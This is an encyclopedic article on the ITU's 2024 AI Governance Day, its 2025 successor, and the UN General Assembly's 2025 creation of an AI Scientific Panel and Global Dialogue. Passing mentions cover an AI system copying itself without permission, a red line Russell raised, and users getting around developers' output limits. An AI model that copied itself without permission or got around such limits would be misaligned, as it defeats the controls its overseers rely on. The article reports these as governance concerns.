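# The ITU's AI Governance Day and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

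## The ITU, AI for Good and the Global Digital Compact

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Geneva, where it is based, hosted three meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) governance with similar names between 2024 and 2026. AI Governance Day was a policy meeting that the ITU ran on 29 May 2024, the day before AI for Good, its annual conference on uses of AI. The ITU held a second edition on 10 July 2025 and renamed it the AI Governance Dialogue. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It is not an ITU event, although the ITU is one of four UN bodies that share its secretariat. The Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, again alongside AI for Good.

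The Global Dialogue originated in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. By then the ITU had been organizing AI conferences for seven years, under a mandate that barely covered AI governance.

### What the ITU may decide

The ITU has 194 member states. Companies, research bodies and universities can also join, as Sector Members, Associates or Academia, but only states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference. The conference is the agency's highest authority and meets every four years. Three bureaux, for radio, standards and development, do the technical work under a secretary-general. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, has held that post since 2023.

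The ITU's binding authority is over radio, where governments agree on the use of frequencies and satellite orbits in a treaty, the Radio Regulations. Its technical standards, published as Recommendations, are voluntary for countries and companies unless national law makes them compulsory. Much of its AI work consists of such standards. The ITU counted over 220 AI-related standards published or in development in May 2024 (*Moving AI governance from principles to practice*) and more than 470 by November 2025 (ITU, 2025). They cover subjects such as machine learning in 5G networks, the environmental footprint of AI systems and identity management for AI agents.

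The ITU cannot make binding rules on AI. Even its policy forum, where governments and industry discuss regulatory questions, adopts only non-binding opinions by consensus, and the ITU's preparatory paper for the 2026 forum rules out "prescriptive regulatory outcomes". At the ITU's press briefing before the 2024 summit, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained of a severe lack of enforceable ways to stop people building unsafe AI. He wanted standards to require mathematical proof that a system will not cross agreed red lines, such as copying itself without permission. The ITU could describe such a proof in a Recommendation, but it could not compel anyone to supply one.

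The ITU's specific mandate on AI rests on Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which its Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest. Under the resolution, which does not use the word "governance", the ITU is to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" and to foster the networks on which AI runs, both "within its mandate and core competencies". The preamble notes that UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency), the OECD and other standards bodies are already working on AI. The secretary-general is to keep cooperating with other UN agencies, for instance through AI for Good.

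### The dispute over its remit

Long before anyone at the ITU discussed AI, governments argued about how far the agency should reach beyond networks into internet governance. A 2012 treaty conference split over the issue. Two years later, the US ambassador Daniel Sepulveda was "happy" with a plenipotentiary conference that had limited the agency's role in internet governance, as Ermert reported in *ITU Plenipotentiary Outcome Limiting UN Agency Role In Internet Governance Deemed “Success”* (2014). Civil-society groups complained separately that the ITU is too closed. According to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*, attempts to open its internet-policy discussions to more participants failed again that year.

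In 2026 the United States extended the argument to AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told an audience in New Delhi, as Common Dreams reported. On 22 September President Trump announced that the country would rename AI "super intelligence" and called international control of it a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The American proposal for that November's plenipotentiary in Doha would have put the new term into Resolution 214, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. Resolution 214 had grown partly out of a US-Canadian draft. Rutkowski considered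 the five other proposals modest. They came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam jointly.

The conference closed on 27 November with 179 states attending and 158 signing its Final Acts. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the agreed priorities, and the ITU announced consensus on AI in a headline in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements*. Gibson (2026) notes in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that these outcomes determine the agency's work programmes. The ITU was already working on standards, so the announced priority does not settle whether it may also work on governance. The provisional Final Acts should show what happened to the American ban, but the ITU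 has opened them only to authorized users. Members re-elected Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes, Pham (2026) reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

In Doha, the Internet Society, a non-profit, also opposed a wider remit for the ITU, but its concern was internet architecture and identifiers. Multi-stakeholder bodies already manage these, and are open to companies, engineers and civil society as well as governments.

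The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the secretary-general sent to its Council in March, some months before Doha, describes the agency's AI programme as "grounded in mandates adopted by Member States" through ITU and UN resolutions. The ITU's November 2025 paper had named three of them: Resolution 214 and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one of which the United States sponsored. This answers the critics on the ITU's seat in the secretariat of the Global Dialogue, because the General Assembly created that body. It is a weaker answer on governance meetings that the ITU calls on its own initiative. The American-sponsored resolution mentions governance frameworks for AI but urges states and other stakeholders to develop them, and the closest Resolution 214 comes to authorizing such meetings is its instruction to continue AI for Good.

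### AI for Good and the UN working group

AI for Good began in 2017 to find uses of AI that would serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, climate and other issues. It still feels like a trade fair. The ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024) describes over 100 exhibitors, a start-up contest, an exoskeleton that let a paralysed tennis player walk, and a suitcase that steers blind travellers around obstacles. More than 40 UN agencies worked on that year's summit.

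The Swiss government co-convened the summit. Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, called it "a useful blueprint for AI governance" and stressed that the movement was based in Geneva. According to the ITU's home page, Switzerland plans to hold its own Geneva AI Summit in June 2027, back-to-back with AI for Good.

Over 5,000 people from 147 countries attended in person in 2024. The ITU reports more than 11,000 participants for 2025 and, in *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), over 12,000 from 177 countries for 2026. The later figures overstate the growth because they include a second gathering that the ITU held at the same time for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). WSIS is a UN process on digital development that began in 2003 and holds an annual forum in Geneva.

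At the start of 2024, the ITU surveyed its members and found that 85% had no AI regulations or policies. That May, it held a policy day before the AI for Good summit for the first time. The ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes Bogdan-Martin as telling the participants, "It's the risks of AI that keep us all awake at night."

The ITU has also led the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI with UNESCO since 2021. The group coordinates UN bodies' work on AI but has no authority over governments. It had almost 50 participating entities in late 2025 and over 60 by March 2026. By then, the ITU and UNESCO were also serving as its permanent secretariat. The group has written ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and helped to build a public directory of UN projects. The directory is based on an annual report that the ITU prepares. The report listed 406 projects in 2024 and 729 in 2025.

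The group's main text on governance, a white paper of May 2024, surveys the UN's existing institutions, functions and international norms that could apply to AI. This focus implies that governments have less reason to create a new agency and more reason to use existing ones, including the ITU. The ITU presented the group's resources that month as a contribution to the Global Digital Compact, which governments were then negotiating.

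### How the Compact came about

The Compact came out of UN headquarters in New York. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces it to 2020, when UN members pledged on the organization's 75th anniversary to improve digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres took up the pledge in his 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. In May 2023, the United Nations' policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023) named three areas where cooperation was urgent: closing the digital divide, keeping the online world open and safe, and governing AI.

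That October Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with members from governments, companies and universities. The body initially called for a global AI fund with an initial $10 billion and a "small, agile" AI office inside the UN secretariat, according to a presentation that Devex obtained for *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. The headline suggests that Washington was unenthusiastic about a larger UN role well before Trump's return. The body's final report appeared in September 2024, within days of the Compact's adoption. It recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on the margins of existing UN meetings.

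Governments took up both ideas, but on the fund they only requested voluntary financing options. They adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Its AI commitments are under Objective 5, "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity" (Our Future Agenda, *Download on the Global Digital Compact*). A later UN draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), repeats members' decision to establish a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel" on AI and to "initiate a Global Dialogue on AI Governance".

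The Compact adds that the Panel should have balanced geographical representation and use evidence to assess impacts, risks and opportunities. The Dialogue should involve governments and all relevant stakeholders, and should take place alongside existing UN conferences. The Compact gives little further detail. Our Future Agenda compared the Panel to the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, but noted that countries were still working out how much authority the Panel would have. Countries negotiated the terms for several months, and the General Assembly adopted them only in August 2025, as CADE reported in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

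### What the ITU asked for and what it got

The ITU submitted its own proposals for the Compact in 2023. They open with WSIS, and AI comes fourth, after connectivity, internet fragmentation and human rights online. The AI chapter mostly repeats what ITU members and national regulators had already agreed. In it, the ITU recommends that stakeholders work together across sectors, that developing countries (especially the poorest) take part in policy work, that formal regulation leave room for self-regulation, and that rules on data be clear and enforceable. The ITU did not propose a scientific panel or a global dialogue in the submission.

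The ITU's submission promotes WSIS. It presents the WSIS principles of 2003 and 2005 as the foundations of an information society for all, recommends the WSIS Forum as a place where stakeholders can meet, and annexes the forum's messages on the Compact. The forum also made a separate submission, *Contribution for the Global Digital Compact (GDC)*. The ITU had good reason to promote WSIS, since it organizes the forum with other UN agencies, and a new agreement with its own follow-up in New York could have drawn ministers and money away from Geneva. Guterres promoted the Compact in a video message to the 2023 forum, IISD reported.

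The ITU got a fair amount of this in the final text. Governments reaffirm the outcomes of WSIS and commit to working through existing processes. They call on standards bodies, of which the ITU is one, to cooperate on AI standards, and they name Giga, the ITU's project with UNICEF to connect schools, as something to build on. They do not put the ITU in charge of the Panel or the Dialogue.

The agency has since argued that the Compact should be carried out through its own forums. An ITU table for its Council's working group on WSIS matches a Compact target on connectivity to WSIS action lines, the headings under which that process organizes its work, and lists the WSIS Forum among the means of delivery. CADE's *ITU outlines progress on Global Digital Compact implementation* reports that the ITU also cites guidance from AI for Good and an AI toolkit it produced with UNESCO and other agencies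 as part of its contribution. The ITU's November 2025 paper quotes the outcome of that year's WSIS event, where participants found the WSIS Forum and AI for Good "not only relevant but indispensable" for implementing the Compact. The quotation is weak evidence of what governments at large wanted, because people who had travelled to an ITU-hosted event were likely to hold that view.

The ITU benefited more from the phrase about the margins of existing conferences than from any of these arguments. The Compact named no conference, so any UN body with a large enough gathering could offer to host the Dialogue. The ITU held one every summer and had already tried out a governance meeting alongside it in May 2024, while negotiators in New York were working on a revised draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). At that meeting, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general,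 urged participants "not to wait for treaties".

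## AI Governance Day in 2024 and its 2025 successor

On the morning of 29 May 2024, the ITU held a closed session at Geneva's international conference centre for about 200 people, who had been invited or had bought a Leaders Pass, a paid ticket to the summit. Anyone could attend the afternoon session for free or watch it online.

### The closed morning

According to the ITU's *AI Governance Day 2024 Report* (2024), the ITU prepared briefing notes with outside experts and sent them to the morning's guests about two weeks in advance. It also asked for case studies of attempts to put AI rules into practice, including "less successful" ones, according to its programme page, *Maximizing benefits, minimizing risks and bridging the AI tooling gap*. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, moderated.

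After Bogdan-Martin's speech, an opinion poll and a panel, the guests split up among 20 tables of ten. The ITU had planned the seating to balance geography and gender. Each table had ministers or regulators, UN officials, people from companies, universities or civil society, an expert adviser and a note-taker. Guests also wrote ideas on cards, and the organizers collected about 150. The moderators then reported back to the room and ran the poll again.

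The morning followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. This lets ministers speak off script, but it also makes the results hard to use, because the ITU's account of the tables lists many proposals without names or any indication of how many people supported each. Some of the proposals conflict. The tables on implementation proposed an international AI governance agency, but Emma Theofelus, Namibia's information minister, said in her public summary of the morning that there was no need to build new institutions. The poll might have shown which view was more common. It put ten statements to the guests, five on AI and five on its governance, and the ITU printed the before-and-after results as charts without commenting on whether opinions had changed.

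Because of the same rule, it is unclear who argued what on the opening panel. The ITU lists seven panellists, among them Stuart Russell, OpenAI's Lane Dilg, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury and Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology. The ITU's account attributes no argument to Harris, because he did not speak on an afternoon panel. Someone on the opening panel warned that AI companies were racing for market share at the expense of safety, and that society had already failed to foresee the harms of social media. The speaker could have been Harris, who is known for saying this about social media, or someone else.

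### The three themes

Each table took one of three themes. The first was the regulatory landscape, particularly which rules should be international. The briefing notes suggested international rules for AI in warfare, human rights and cross-border data, and national rules for consumer protection and for uses in fields such as health care or policing. Two Oxford researchers compiled a list of existing initiatives, 29 multilateral and 14 national. Most of the national entries are strategies or guidelines rather than laws.

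Bogdan-Martin used the ITU's survey to make the same point. According to the report's foreword, the 85% without AI rules is a share of the member states that responded. The ITU had 193 member states at the time but did not publish how many responded, so the figure cannot be converted into a number of countries. Governments with nothing to report may also have been less likely to reply.

For the second theme, implementation, the ITU described an "AI governance paradox". People often complain that law lags behind technology, but the tools for checking AI systems also lag behind the law. The ITU gave examples:

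- A government can require companies to report large training runs, but methods for detecting an unreported one were only beginning to appear.
- Nobody had a comprehensive and reliable way to test a model for safety.
- Developers struggled to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, from theft.
- Users could get around the limits that developers set on a model's outputs.

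This is the most useful part of the report, because governments can learn from it which of their rules they could not yet enforce. Reinhard Scholl, the summit's programme chair, also focused on the gap in his summary (Scholl, 2024, in *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*).

The briefing notes suggested using compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, to get around the problem. Compute is easier to measure than data or algorithms because it needs specialized chips and data centres that use a lot of energy. Cloud companies could therefore act as intermediaries for regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules. The ITU's listed sources include a paper Trager had co-written on this idea. The notes acknowledged that cloud companies cannot monitor smaller models that people train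 and run on ordinary hardware.

The third theme was inclusion and trust. An estimated 2.6 billion people were offline in 2023, and generative models work best in English because developers train them mainly on English text. The notes also record a fear that foreign suppliers would capture much of the value and knowledge that AI creates in poorer countries. Suggestions from the tables included taxing compute to give companies an incentive to take inclusion seriously, and setting up test environments that civil society would help oversee.

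### A preview from Singapore

Midway through the morning, participants linked up with the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which was holding its last in-person meeting in Singapore. Carme Artigas, one of its two co-chairs, listed six conclusions the body had reached after more than 40 consultations with over 1,000 experts. According to the ITU, the first was that policymakers need reliable and timely scientific information on AI's capabilities and risks. The second was that a regular dialogue should link existing governance efforts. The other four concerned standards, support for the global South, pooled money and computing power, and a mechanism to coordinate these efforts.

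Less than four months later, governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue in the Compact. The Geneva audience heard both ideas early but did not originate them. Artigas was reporting conclusions from a separate process, before the table discussions had begun. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, also spoke from Singapore and pointed to September's UN summit as the chance to put AI governance into the Compact.

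### Ministers and officials in public

The afternoon program lasted nearly four and a half hours. A year later, Lamanauskas said that more than 1,500 people had attended the governance day itself. The ITU (2024) had announced that ministers and regulators from over 70 governments, nearly half of them from developing countries, would attend.

Three ministers opened with their impressions of the morning's four-hour closed meeting. Theofelus wanted less fragmentation among UN agencies, governments and regional bodies, and common standards that countries could adapt. Mauricio Lizcano of Colombia feared that companies and countries would put winning the AI race ahead of safety, and said that AI should not be a discussion among elites. Zunaid Ahmed Palak of Bangladesh promoted a planned government AI called G Brain, then warned about a fake photograph that had circulated after a recent cyclone.

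Officials from the main AI powers then described their own rules. Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission said that under the EU's AI Act, national bodies would check high-risk systems before they go on sale. Alan Davidson of the US Commerce Department described voluntary commitments by companies, President Biden's executive order and a new AI safety institute. Shan Zhongde, a Chinese vice-minister, said China was writing separate standards for fields such as finance, health and transport. South Korea's Dohyun Kang stressed AI safety testing, a theme of the summit Seoul had just hosted.

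Hiroshi Yoshida of Japan wanted these systems to be interoperable, meaning they should work together without every country taking the same action. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the Council of Europe's AI committee, compared AI to engines, saying that governments regulate drivers, roads and the effects of engines but have no single law on engines. The panel endorsed cooperation, but the endorsement did not require any country to change its rules.

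Speakers on a later panel with Namibia, Uruguay and India disagreed more clearly about the AI safety institutes that richer countries were setting up. India's Niraj Verma liked the idea because start-ups would have guidelines to follow. Theofelus objected that the name implies a threat, and thought a country with Namibia's resources might do better to give the work to an existing institution.

### The safety and open-source panels

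Russell told the safety panel that AI companies should prove their systems are safe before selling them, just as an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness and a medicine has to pass clinical trials. Applying the same rule to AI is hard because nobody can see clearly how large models reach their outputs. He also warned the industry that nuclear engineers had put great effort into safety, yet "Chernobyl ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry," according to the ITU.

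Russell's technical worry was that people cannot write down everything they want from a machine, and he said that training language models to imitate humans is even worse. According to the ITU, his alternative was "assistance games", in which the system does not know at the outset what people want. This is meant to give it a reason to ask and to accept correction. He was cautiously optimistic, but thought researchers were in a race to learn to control AI before someone built a system with general human abilities.

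Dilg, speaking for OpenAI, replied that safety and innovation cannot be separated. She said the company released its models in stages and learned from the response. She also cited a new safety committee, published security measures and labels that record the origin of AI-generated images. She and Russell disagree about timing, because he wants the evidence before release and staged release produces some of it when the public is already using the product.

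Chowdhury recommended starting from how people use a system, not from the model alone, because some safeguards are institutional or legal. She also asked how testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave would know when they were done. If they cannot know, a regulator has no sound basis for Russell's certificate, and OpenAI has none for deciding that a model is ready for its next stage. Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi added that a safe system must reflect human values, which are hard to define.

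The next panel discussed whether developers should publish their models. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation said that 80% to 90% of the code in any modern computing system is open source, and that large language models would not exist without open tools. He wanted a standard for what counts as an "open" model and regulation that falls on those best equipped to handle it. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta, which publishes model weights but keeps its training data private, described openness as a spectrum and opposed blanket rules. Google's Melike Yetken Krilla preferred to test a model before deciding "how and at what level to release" it. Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called open source a tool for reaching other goals, such as transparency, competition and safety.

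The strongest objection to open release, included in the morning's briefing notes, was that nobody can recall a dangerous model or make users install a fix once a developer has published it. A panel of five speakers, two from AI companies and none from a government, concluded that open and closed models both have appropriate uses.

### The 2025 AI Governance Dialogue

The second edition took place on 10 July 2025, the third day of a four-day summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre. Lamanauskas opened it by welcoming people to "the second AI Governance Day, to AI Governance Dialogue this year", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). Besides the name, the main change was that the event now had two co-chairs from governments. Majed Al Mesmar headed the United Arab Emirates' telecoms and digital regulator. Anne Bouverot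 was France's special envoy for AI and had led the work on the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. She missed the opening but joined later.

The closed part shrank from a morning to a two-hour lunch for 200 invited guests. Lamanauskas promised that its conclusions would be presented at the end of the day.

Attendance at the governance sessions is harder to establish for 2025 than for 2024 because the ITU gave no separate total for them. Lamanauskas compared the previous year's 1,500 with "over 9,000 of you" at Palexpo, 76% of them from developing countries, but the second figure covers everyone in the building. The co-chairs' count of more than ten thousand has the same problem, as it is close to the 11,000 that the ITU (2025) reported for the whole week.

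Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* describes a panel on advanced AI at that year's summit with Heikkilä, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging service Signal, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance* reports that speakers in another session said start-ups want regulation as long as it is clear and consistent across borders, and suggested that small countries such as Greece could try out new approaches.

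### The ten points

The day's main product was the two-page *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Its ten points call for practical implementation, participation by all stakeholders, transparency, inclusion, help for countries that lack expertise, environmental sustainability, attention to individual sectors, standards and safety tools, governance of compute and large models, and national policies that fit together.

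The point on safety tools covers technical standards, benchmarks (fixed tests for comparing models) and audit protocols (agreed steps for inspecting a system). The co-chairs want international multi-stakeholder processes to develop these tools using evidence. This would suit the ITU, which runs such a process. The co-chairs also repeat the need that the ITU had identified a year earlier, but they do not say which missing test should come first or who should pay for it.

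On compute, the co-chairs write that governance becomes more important as models grow more capable, and they ask for risk assessments, accountability and access to computing power. These requests reflect the aims of both poorer countries, which want more computing power, and people worried about dangerous models, who want closer supervision of whoever has the most. The statement sets no threshold above which supervision would begin and assigns nobody to carry it out. The 2024 briefing notes were more specific, listing four tasks for cloud companies.

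The format tends to produce this kind of vagueness. Two chairs have a day to summarize a large meeting, no government has to sign, and the chairs gain nothing by including a sentence that might offend a participant. The text describes itself both as "the co-chairs' vision" and as representing "the commitment of diverse stakeholders", but it names no commitment that any of them made. In its review of the year, the ITU said that the event had "defined practical priorities". The more tangible result came a day later, when the ITU and other standards bodies launched a shared database of AI standards at the summit's standards programme.

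A short text that officials from two governments have put their names to is still easier to pass on than 150 anonymous cards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which the ITU published after the General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue, suggested that the ten points "could serve as an input" to the Dialogue. The report is also franker than the statement, recording that researchers disagree about how catastrophic risks from AI arise and how to manage them, and mentioning a participant who lamented at least five years of discussion without agreement on a governance model. It also discusses verification, meaning independent ways to confirm that a developer or a government is keeping its safety commitments, which addresses the enforcement problem from 2024 that the ten points mostly leave aside.

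### Access, sponsors and the choice of speakers

The Leaders Pass is the easiest part of the format to criticize, since it let people pay for a place in a closed meeting with ministers. In the ITU's defence, it deliberately mixed the tables, listed the morning's participants on the summit website and streamed the afternoon. In 2026 it introduced an entry fee for the summit itself, which it said would "support an enhanced event experience" (ITU, 2026). Independent researchers and small firms outside the ITU have to pay, while member states, UN agencies, civil-society organizations and under-18s still enter free. Companies and universities that belong to the ITU get a discount.

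Companies also help fund the summit. The top tier of sponsors in 2026 consisted of Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute, Deloitte and three Chinese telecoms operators. The first three each had an executive among the featured speakers. This does not show that they bought the slots, as the ITU would probably want Microsoft's president on stage anyway. But the ITU's announcements do not explain what a sponsor or a "session partner" receives, so sponsorship may still have helped them get the slots. An Amazon policy executive, Sasha Rubel, also chaired the 2025 panel on governing advanced AI, and Amazon's cloud business was a second-tier sponsor the following year.

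The ITU has its own interests to protect. In 2024 one of its officials, Bilel Jamoussi, moderated the panel on AI standards, whose three speakers were senior officials of the ITU and its two sister standards bodies. He asked whether the three bodies' partnership was coordinating AI standards effectively, and all three speakers said yes.

### No third edition in 2026

Bogdan-Martin had told the 2024 audience that the ITU would keep holding the event, but its 2026 programme contained no AI Governance Day or AI Governance Dialogue. The General Assembly's Global Dialogue took place in the same week, and the ITU instead offered a "multistakeholder dialogue on AI standards and policy" at the summit. The topics were narrower and more technical: the security of AI agents, testing and benchmarking, deepfakes, quantum technology and the energy demands of data centres. *From principles to practice*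 (ITU, 2026) described the agency's policy sessions as building on the UN meeting.

It also created the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. The other members include Estonia's president and policymakers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Niger, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the commissioners used the first meeting to call for urgent action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. These themes also appear in the ten points.

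## What the General Assembly created in August 2025

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The first three of its twelve paragraphs set up the Scientific Panel, and the next five set up the Global Dialogue. The last four cover capacity-building, staff, funding and the future of both bodies.

### The Scientific Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Secretary-General publishes criteria, invites applications and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must balance expertise, disciplines, regions and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect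 their impartiality, and members must continue to disclose them. The resolution does not specify who checks these disclosures or whether the public may see them.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year for the Assembly, and may add briefs on particular themes. It reviews existing research and does none of its own. The Panel presents the report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can discuss its work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

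Governments do not approve the Panel's report, whereas at the IPCC they go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and an assessment takes six or seven years. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes this comparison in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The IPCC also has a plenary of governments to set its rules of procedure. According to Oweke, the states negotiating over the AI panel could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, so the Panel's officers have to write the rules themselves.

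### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets every year for up to two days alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session includes a plenary open to all stakeholders, a segment for senior government representatives, the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The resolution lists seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to high-performance computing
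- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so no delegation can block a sentence in it and none has to act on it. The ITU's event in July 2025 also had two government co-chairs who issued a text, but the UN negotiators did not copy the arrangement from that event, because they had written a similar one into their draft by mid-May.

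Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

### Civilian AI only

The resolution's preamble limits both bodies to the non-military domain, a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts. The second draft only described the Compact's commitments as non-military. In the third, the resolution itself did "not touch" military AI, which might have left the Panel free to study it on its own initiative. The fourth draft removed that possibility by also limiting "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly kept this wording.

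As a result, the Panel's first report leaves out lethal autonomous weapons. It covers the risk that terrorists or other private groups could use AI to make biological weapons, but not the risk that militaries could do the same. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) objected during the talks that many AI systems are dual-use. If an army and a police force buy the same surveillance system, the Panel can examine only the police's use of it.

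### How AI for Good became the first venue

Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, led the talks, which began in January 2025. In February they issued the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which proposed holding the Dialogue alongside existing meetings, "including in New York and Geneva", but did not name a specific conference.

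The first revised draft, of 15 May, made AI for Good the venue for the 2026 Dialogue, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. It would also have created a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year and choose the place and date of later Dialogues. Three weeks later, negotiators had dropped the plenary and instead named the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation in New York as the venue for 2027.

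The main changes after that were as follows.

| Clause | Draft 2 (4 June) | Draft 3 (24 June) | Draft 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | AI for Good in 2026, New York forum in 2027 | Same venues, but only "initially"; Geneva and New York alternate | As draft 3 | As draft 3 |
| Secretariat | Staff from across the UN, within existing resources | Adds the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | As draft 3 | As draft 3 |
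| Text on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact review | A separate resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | As draft 3 | As draft 3 |
| Future of both bodies | Assembly "shall" review them | Assembly "may" decide on their continuation | As draft 3 | As draft 3 |

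The UN General Assembly's third draft was a mixed result for the ITU. By using the word "initially", the negotiators gave AI for Good only the first session, since a later Geneva session could be held alongside another UN conference. But they also added to the secretariat clause the working group that the ITU leads with UNESCO. The drafts do not show whether anyone traded one for the other. Oweke says the secretariat clause was written this way because governments did not want to leave the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which coordinates digital policy across the UN. Oweke also describes UN bodies lobbying governments for mandates at each other's expense, without naming any of them.

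The bargaining is easier to follow in paragraph 8. CADE reported that the plan for a separate resolution on AI governance was contentious. Negotiators reduced it first to a declaration and then to consultations. On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the version with the declaration under a silence procedure, meaning the text would stand unless a government objected before a deadline. They gave governments less than a day to object. A fifth draft followed on 1 August, so at least one government presumably did.

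### What governments disagreed about

In June the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, said it could not support the UN General Assembly's second draft. According to Global Partners Digital, the bloc wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws, and insisted that states should come first in AI governance. The third draft, a week after the complaint, met some of these demands. The second draft had listed the topic of capacity only as "capacity gaps". The third had a full clause on computing power and skills, a new topic on open-source AI and a separate paragraph on capacity-building by UN agencies.

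Governments also argued about their own influence over the Panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a bigger say in nominations and a loose channel through which states could guide the Panel's administration, and that richer countries opposed any such channel. The first revised draft proposed a 20-person appointment committee, half chosen by states and half by the Secretary-General. Negotiators dropped the committee, and Global Partners Digital complained that outside groups had lost their part in the selection. By the fourth draft, the reference to nominations by member states was also gone. The final text restored it, but the Secretary-General still draws up the list.

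Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies. But by Oweke's count, four of the 40 people eventually appointed work mainly for such companies in the United States.

When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". Denmark welcomed the consensus on behalf of the EU, which had made the Panel's scientific independence a priority. The United States did not demand a vote on the text, although it demanded one on another resolution that morning and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

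### Staff and money

Under paragraph 10, the Secretary-General is to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", so the Assembly created two bodies without giving him new money to run them. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, pointed out that the UN was cutting its workforce at the time and that ODET had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on donations.

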